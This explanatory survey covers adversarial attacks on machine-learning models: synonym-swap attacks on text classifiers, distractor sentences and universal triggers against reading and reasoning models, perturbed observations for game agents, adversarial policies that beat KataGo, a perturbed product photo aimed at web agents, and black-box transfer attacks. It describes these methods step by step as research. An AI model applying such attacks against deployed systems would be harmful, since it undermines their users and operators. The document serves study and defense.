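5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and use a separate model to compare the new sentence with the old. Discard the candidate if the two are not similar enough.
6. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and go on to the next word.

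One review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier relabeled the review as positive.

The hardest target was BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapted to each task with further training. On reviews from the website Yelp, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, with 13.9% of the words changed and an average of 827 queries per review. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BERT's accuracy on this task fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. The ranking in the first two steps matters a great deal. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but changing the same share of words chosen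 at random cut it only to 68.3%.

Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered examples from SNLI. The labels matched those given to the original versions for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. Some substitutions were obvious errors, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another man. Replacing "kid" with "girl" can also change the correct answer in SNLI, because a sentence about a kid doesn't imply that the kid is a girl.

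### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

Morris and colleagues thought these checks were too lenient. Jin and colleagues had asked people whether the two versions were similar, and people may say yes just because most of the words match. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack that also swaps synonyms averaged 2.70. Both are well below 4, the score for "agree".

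In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Judges shown a mix of real and altered film reviews could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the worst examples, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier would arguably be right to call negative.

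Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with stricter rules. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, thresholds they had chosen with the help of human ratings, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the share of texts on which the attack fooled BERT collapsed:

| Collection | Task | Original rules | Stricter rules |
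|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs from varied sources | 95.1% | 14.8% |

TextFooler's high success rate had depended mainly on replacements that were not close synonyms. On Yelp, removing the stricter rule for synonyms brought success back up from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. A more thorough search didn't make up for the loss. Under the strict rules, a genetic algorithm that combined and mutated altered texts fooled BERT on 12.0% of short film reviews instead of 10.6%, but it used about 160 times as many queries.

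The criticism is right about meaning, but it doesn't show that nearly all the original attacks were invalid, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly negative, so that its correct label stays the same. By that standard, the 92% agreement on labels for film reviews supports TextFooler, although it comes from only 100 texts and two judges. Morris and colleagues accept that some attackers face looser constraints than theirs. They also leave open how well BERT would withstand attacks that rephrase whole sentences, which they did not test.

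### Adding a misleading sentence

An attacker can avoid the problem of synonyms by leaving the original text alone and adding to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with SQuAD, a collection of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. They built each extra sentence in four steps:

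1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

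The main attack tried up to five approved sentences, adding each one separately to the end of the paragraph, and kept the one that made the model's answer worst. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer and has a maximum of 100. The attack lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models examined closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

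A second attack did not require grammatical text. It started with ten random words and repeatedly replaced each one with whichever common word or word from the question lowered the models' performance the most. The resulting strings were meaningless, but they reduced the average F1 of those four models to 6.7.

People also did worse under the main attack, dropping from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of this drop comes from the scoring, which takes the worst result from up to five versions of each paragraph, so an ordinary mistake on any version lowers the score. Adding one randomly chosen approved sentence gives a fairer comparison. People then lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost almost 29 on average.

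Jia and Liang contrast this weakness with image classifiers' oversensitivity to unimportant changes. The reading models were "overly stable". They treated a sentence about NBC and foreign television as an answer to a question about ABC and domestic television because most of the words matched.

Retraining one model on paragraphs with such sentences raised its F1 under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the extra sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, little better than the original model's 34.3. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a particular set of fake answers.

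### One phrase for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short phrases that cause errors in front of almost any text, much like the universal perturbations for images. They adapted HotFlip's formula to whole words. The search starts with a meaningless phrase such as "the the the" and computes g, the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants, averaged over a batch of texts. If e is the embedding of a word in the phrase, the attacker looks through the vocabulary for the replacement e′ that makes

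(e′ − e) · g

as small as possible. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The attacker makes the replacement, moves on to the next word and repeats the process with new batches until the phrase stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues searched for a phrase that would make a classifier of film reviews mistake positive reviews for negative ones. They excluded words that express an opinion, since adding "awful" to a positive review would prove little. The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting this phrase at the start of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

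An attack can add a single word to the text. One model correctly classified 89.5% of the SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but only 0.03% after "nobody" was added before the second sentence. "Nobody" makes the sentence negative, which could change the correct answer, but adding "championship", which negates nothing, still reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

The SNLI triggers work because of patterns in the training data. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in SNLI, and the model had learned to rely on that association. Wallace and colleagues found that, even without a search, adding other strongly associated words, such as "no" or "tv", reduced a second model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to between 1% and 4%.

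For SQuAD, the attacker chose an answer in advance and put it in a string of mostly meaningless words at the start of the paragraph. One such string made a reading model answer "new york" to 46.7% of questions that begin with "where". Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and keeping the other words raised the success rate to 49.2%, so much of the effect came from the surrounding words. The model also relied heavily on the type of question. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question to just "where", "who" or "when", the attacks succeeded every time.

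*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect phrases as odd as "zoning tapping fiennes". This objection holds for the early triggers, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that work and look natural to people. Researchers still study triggers on newer models, and *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) examines some that make models trained to follow instructions perform worse on ordinary benchmarks.

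Chat models also face attacks that overcome their refusals and attacks that plant instructions in documents they process. Models have become more resistant to planted instructions, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that these attacks succeed less than 4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Cats and mathematics

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, which might help them ignore irrelevant text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attack called CatAttack, which adds a sentence to a math problem without changing the problem.

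Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so the search for misleading sentences used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. Another language model, GPT-4o, proposed additions to each problem, and a third model judged whether V3's new answer was wrong. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the search succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 could originally solve. About 114 of the altered problems also made the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answer wrongly. When people checked these, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of that group, which leaves roughly 55 real successes.

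From these, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that can follow any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The table gives the error rate as a multiple of each model's normal rate. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's output.

| Added sentence | R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
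| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The cat sentence made the attack famous but had no measurable effect on R1. Yet the paper's summary says the sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, and The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reports that phrases like it triple error rates.

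The tripling comes from the last row, where R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. That row counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If the sentences had no effect and R1 made independent errors 1.5% of the time, it would still fail at least once in three tries on 4.4% of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Unless the normal rate already allows for three tries, chance could explain most of the combined effect. However, real errors cluster on hard problems, so they are not independent, and the rate expected by chance would be lower.

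The results for single sentences are better evidence, and two of them suggest a real but small effect on R1. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is between three and four errors, so doubling it adds only three or four more.

The sentence that works best against R1 suggests an answer, so it is not really irrelevant. On one geometry problem, R1 found the correct answer, 61, in 2,346 tokens. With that sentence added, it wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions and settled on 175, giving the suggestion in the problem as a reason. A student might do the same if the suggestion seemed to come from the teacher.

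The triggers led to longer answers more often than wrong ones. With a trigger added, responses were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28.0% of cases for R1 and 26.4% for OpenAI's o1. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because a reasoning model's answers differ in length between runs.

R1 and o1 are now far behind the best models, and the closest tests from 2026 use other distractions and mostly small models. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to math word problems, which lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. They still did much better than standard models, one of which fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, but they used about five times as many tokens. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model placed far more weight on the distracting text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, though this correlation doesn't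 prove that the extra attention caused the errors. *Seirênes* (2026) trains a model on distractions that change as it improves.

The most harmful distractions in *DAGGER* were quantities belonging to people or things connected with the subject of the problem, which led to error rates of 46% to 94%. These distractions are more like Jia and Liang's sentence about NBC than a fact about cats.

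## How can an attacker make a trained agent act badly?

An attacker can make a reinforcement-learning agent fail in two ways. The first is an observation attack, in which the attacker alters what the agent sees without changing the world. This requires access to the agent's camera or data feed. The second is an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail, using only legal actions in a world the two share. To use one, the attacker only needs to be allowed to play against the agent.

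### Altering the screen

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that play four Atari games. Each agent saw the last four frames of its game as small grayscale pictures and chose an action. The method needs a correct label, which a game doesn't supply, so they treated the agent's highest-rated action as correct and changed the pixels to make that action less likely. This only makes sense if the agent plays well, so they attacked only the best agents from each training method.

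In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale cut the agent's score by half or more. This change is smaller than the 1/255 steps of an ordinary image file, so an attacker would have to write directly into the network's input.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change per pixel, which let the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels and did the most damage. In the table-tennis game Pong, the best such perturbation was in effect a fake ball below the real one. A person might chase the fake ball too, so this is a less convincing adversarial example than faint noise.

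### Attacking only when it matters

Most frames of Pong are unimportant, because the ball is far from the paddle and any move will do. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's own preferences to find the frames that matter. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, they computed

c(s) = highest π(a|s) − lowest π(a|s)

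and attacked only when c(s) exceeded a threshold. An agent that gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 has a c of 0.87, so a wrong move is probably costly. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is 0.03 and the attacker waits. When the attack did strike, it used Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent take the action it liked least.

Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the time steps did as much harm on average as attacking all of them, and it left fewer altered frames for a defender to detect.

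Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to a chosen situation. They trained a separate network to predict future frames, used it to search for a sequence of actions leading to the target, and altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first of those actions. They then repeated the process from the new situation. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in the other two, which had many randomly moving enemies and where the predictions were less accurate. The targets were situations that a random series of actions had reached, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could steer these agents into a disaster.

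### The state-adversarial process

The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added a set B(s), which contains every false state the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. They named the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step goes as follows:

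1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent chooses an action a with probability π(a|ŝ).
4. The world moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent receives R(s, a, s′).

If a car's satellite positioning is off by a meter, the car can plan a sensible route from its estimated position and still hit a wall.

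The value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s. Against the most harmful adversary, it satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state ŝ appears only in the agent's policy π, and everything else depends on the true state. In an ordinary two-player game, by contrast, both players see the true state and the opponent's actions change it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also warns that "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to a different problem, in which the agent sees the true state but faces the worst plausible version of the environment, such as one where a robot's joints have more friction.

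An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't need to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that when an adversary controls the observations, choosing at random can do better, and a best policy may not exist. In their three-state counterexample, the adversary can show the agent the wrong state every time, so the normally optimal policy gets no reward. An agent that acts at random ignores what it sees, so it still gets some. In other tasks, no policy is best from every state, because doing better from one state means doing worse from another.

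They also prove a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that any allowed false state can cause, measured from 0 to 1. The loss in value is then at most αD, where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest possible size of a single reward).

The guarantee is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, although two policies cannot differ in value by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 1%. It still suggests training the agent to keep D small, and Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any change in action that an allowed perturbation could cause.

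They tested this on simulated walking robots, whose observations are joint positions and speeds instead of pictures. The table gives the robots' average reward. The attack column shows the reward under the most harmful of five attacks, and the last column shows the same for robots trained with one version of the penalty.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Worst attack | Worst attack, with penalty |
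|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,074 |

As with handwritten digits, random noise within the same size limit did little harm. Simply training on attacked observations, the standard defense for image classifiers, made these robots perform much worse. The humanoid's reward fell to 234 even without an attack. In Pong, a change of 1/255 per pixel made a standard agent that had won 21–0 lose 0–21.

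### Robots and web agents

The same calculation applies to vision-language-action models, newer neural networks that take a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and return a robot's next movement. An attacker with the weights can choose a wrong movement and use the gradient to find pixel changes that push the model towards it, as Lin and colleagues did with Atari frames. With a printed patch on the table, the attacker would not need to break into the camera feed, but the patch would have to keep working as the arm moves and the view changes.

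A multimodal web agent works from screenshots, and an attacker may be able to supply part of what it sees legitimately. For example, a seller on a shopping site uploads the product photograph that the agent will later look at. Perturbing that photograph is the patch attack from image classification, with the mask M placed over the photograph. The attacker doesn't need to hack the site, but can't change the rest of the page. The perturbation must survive the site's resizing and compression and work next to page content the attacker can't predict.

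### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) objected in *Adversarial Policies* that real attackers can rarely edit an agent's observations. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't add noise to its camera images, and a trader can place orders that a rival's program will see but can't alter anyone else's. They therefore let the attacker control only an opponent's body.

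The victims were simulated robots that earlier researchers had trained in pairs to play against each other. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In another, a kicker shoots at a goal, and in a third, two humanoids wrestle in a sumo ring. The victim's actions are drawn from a fixed policy, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary was rewarded only for winning and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

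In the running game, the adversary beat the victim, the runner, in 86% of games, while a normal opponent won 47%. The adversary never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner failed to cross the line.

The adversary might have won by getting in the victim's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim by replacing its information about the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the opponent won.

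| Victim | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |

The runner did worse against a normal opponent when it could not see that opponent, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the adversary. The adversary had therefore won by influencing what the runner saw, and the runner had been physically able to win all along.

Unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result. An opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games in running and sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in the kicking game. Sumo was harder to attack because a wrestler who falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two other victims.

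Further training against the adversary protected the victim from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that worked by physically interfering with the runner.

### The weak player that beat KataGo

These robots were clumsy, so their weaknesses might have come from poor skill. Lin and colleagues had suggested that stronger agents may be more robust, because the better of their two training methods usually produced agents that were harder to attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested a much stronger victim.

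In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses the network to look ahead. "Visits" measure how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

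KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and updated the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker must be able to run the network on any position, but doesn't need access to its weights. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

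The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go, which gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained a few of the adversary's stones. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with those stones still on the board. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

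Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo produced a different attack, which doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points beside it, until it can capture the whole ring at once. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

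With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary, or 95.7% with the patch. More search helped, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games against a million visits per move and 72% of 50 against ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took a lot of computing power, about 14% of what had gone into KataGo.

The mistake is easy for people to see. In one game annotated on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring with simple moves that a person might find after a few months of play. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it, and it wins against KataGo only by exploiting one specific weakness.

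Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its internal values for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap. The values were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same places in a similar way. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the network evaluates rings, but it is harder to say whether that is an error of perception or of reasoning.

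### Beating the program by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the same website, reports that Pelrine beat the strongest program on the online server KGS in 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points left to win. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

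Other players have since reproduced the attack against several Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Without retraining, the trained adversary did far worse than people against those two programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept planning for moves its new opponents didn't make, whereas a person can adjust to a new opponent.

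The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* sets out two explanations for KataGo's vulnerability. KataGo might have almost the right concept of a living group, with one or two bugs that extra training could remove. Or it might have so many faults that someone can always train a new adversary, however many the developers fix. Attempts to repair KataGo give some evidence about which explanation is right.

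### Three attempts at a defense

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each defended program. They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would avoid and takes a lot of compute to attack. They also hoped extra search would quickly repair any remaining weakness.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest remedy, which was to train KataGo on hand-written positions with rings in them. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and raised its win rate back to 47% against a network from May 2023. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the team behind the later study, reports that a newer adversary won 65% of games against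 the December 2023 network when the network used 4,096 visits, and 27% when it used 65,536. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but Tseng and colleagues found another attack that uses a larger, oblong ring.

They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions makes that capture illegal, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

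For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, but it remained vulnerable to the next one.

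The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to evaluate. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one, estimated that with enough search it plays at the level of top humans, and then attacked it.

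The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries.

| Defense | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
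| Nine rounds of repair | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's computing power to win most games at 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4% against the program with more search. The original adversary had quickly gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at higher amounts of search. The defended program was still exploitable, though, and still made mistakes that people avoid.

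Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person would find every version about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop each one almost separately. It seems to have more than one or two bugs, and the gift attack shows that its faults aren't confined to rings. But the faults don't seem endless and unrelated either, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them. The obstacle is the amount of computing needed, because the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as the repairs.

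Having largely ruled out the type of network as the cause, they suspect self-play. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds a ring on purpose, so it can keep a faulty rule for years without losing because of it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Go since 2024, and other games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternates convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 recorded games by the ring adversary, the mixed network cut the measured "attack probability" from 70.44% to 23.91%. The network judges those positions better, but this is weak evidence of a defense, because nobody trained a new adversary against it and the KataGo record shows that resisting an old attack is easier than resisting a new one.

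KataGo's own training run had moved to transformer models by September 2026. These models may judge rings better, but the vision transformer's failure is a reason to test them with a new attack before assuming that they do.

Wang and colleagues had hoped that training against a varied population of opponents would work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in a two-player fighting game. These methods generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but a newly trained opponent learned to beat each agent more than half the time. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by crouching behind a guard and kicking low at the right moment.

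An attacker may be able to choose the situation instead of the opponent's moves. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched for starting positions in which TiZero, a strong football-playing program, does badly. The search divides the field into 160 squares and groups starting positions by which square the ball is in. It makes small random changes to a starting position and measures how much better another program does from there than TiZero. For each square, it keeps the position with the largest gap. The positions it found include ones where TiZero gets caught offside. Comparing TiZero with another program excludes positions that no known player could handle.

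*When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets the attacker remove some of the agent's legal actions. In a family of small poker games, removing actions the attacker chose did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in the simplest version (50 states), and 4.8 times as much in the largest (5,531 states). The agents did not recover even with further training. This attack is less like an adversarial example than the others, because removing the best action changes the right answer.

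### Legal chess moves, illegal replies

Anyone can check whether a chess move is legal, whereas it takes an expert, or the rest of the game, to establish that a Go move was a blunder. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) attacked 24 small language models that had learned chess only from written lists of moves. The attacker plays White, makes only legal moves, and succeeds if the model ever answers with an illegal one.

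The strongest attack looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it asks the model for the probability of every possible reply, finds the illegal reply b with the highest probability, and then plays the a for which that probability is greatest:

a* = the legal a that maximizes [ max over illegal b of M(b | game so far, a) ],

where M is the probability the model gives. The researchers ran it from 1,000 openings of ten moves each, taken from the model's own training games.

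On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But the attack forced most of the 24 models into an illegal move in nearly every game. One model trained on ten million random games failed in 97.2% of games.

A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess resisted the attack much better, failing in about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was good at steering games back toward familiar positions but hadn't learned the rules any better, so they started it from random legal openings. The attack succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves and in 86.4% after 60. Even an opponent who played at random drew an illegal move from the model in 49.5% of games after those 60 moves, compared with 10.7% from familiar openings. Part of the failure therefore comes from unfamiliar positions alone,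 but the attack makes failure much more common.

The researchers also checked whether the models had lost track of the pieces. They trained a simple decoder to read the position of every piece from a model's internal values. An attack aimed at making the decoder wrong was weak. Of the illegal moves it produced from the Lichess model, only 19.3% were legal on the decoded board. The model usually contained the information needed to reject the move, but the part that chose the move apparently made little use of it.

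## Why does an attack built on one model often work on another?

The adversary that beat KataGo rarely won against other Go programs. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other models much better. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data.

### Different networks, different data

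Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST into two halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbations that caused mistakes on test digits, then gave the altered digits to the other two networks. They repeated the test with the perturbations enlarged from a typical change of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1.

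| Attack built on | Tested on | What differs | Errors, smallest perturbation | Errors, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Layout | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | Training data | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| Random noise | All three | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest perturbations barely raised network C's error rate above the roughly 2% of unaltered digits that the networks already misread. A minimal perturbation moves an image just past the decision boundary of the network it was built on, and another network's boundary may lie slightly farther out. An attacker who wants a perturbation to transfer should therefore make it larger than the minimum.

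Attacks also transfer between quite different kinds of classifier. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) altered images of digits to fool logistic regression, a simple linear method, then gave them to other models. A decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified 87.42% of them. A neural network was the hardest model to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the attack was built on.

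### Attacking a service through a copy

Transfer lets an attacker use gradients against a model whose weights are secret. The attacker needs a surrogate, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to train one with very little data:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels it returns.
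3. Train a surrogate on those labels.
4. Make a new input from each old one by moving it a small step in the direction that changes the surrogate's answer fastest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the larger collection, then attack the surrogate and send the results to the target.

The new input in step 4 is

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F(x)),

where F is the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. This resembles the fast gradient sign method, but its purpose is to find inputs that reveal where the target's answer changes. Surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

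The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service. With 150 starting digits, the surrogate reached an accuracy of 81.20%, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered to fool the surrogate. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy was 67%, and the target still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. An inaccurate surrogate can evidently still produce attacks that work on the target, as long as its decision boundaries lie near the target's.

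Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered digits, respectively, after 800 queries to each. Amazon's classifier turned out to use logistic regression, the same method as the surrogate in that test. With a neural network as the surrogate, the success rate against Amazon's classifier was 87.44% after 800 queries and 96.78% after 6,400.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The researchers uploaded the training digits themselves, and the companies' software automatically trained a classifier on them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in this test from Cloud Vision, a ready-made product that Google trained on its own data. The attacks also changed pixels by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, enough for anyone to see. The experiments still show that keeping the weights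 secret gives little protection.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on ImageNet photographs rather than digits. They built attacks on one of five networks at a time and tested the altered photographs on the other four. All five networks had classified the original photographs correctly, but untargeted attacks reduced the other four networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Targeted attacks always produced the chosen label on the network they were built on, but did so only 0% to 4% of the time on the others, and larger perturbations didn't raise that rate.

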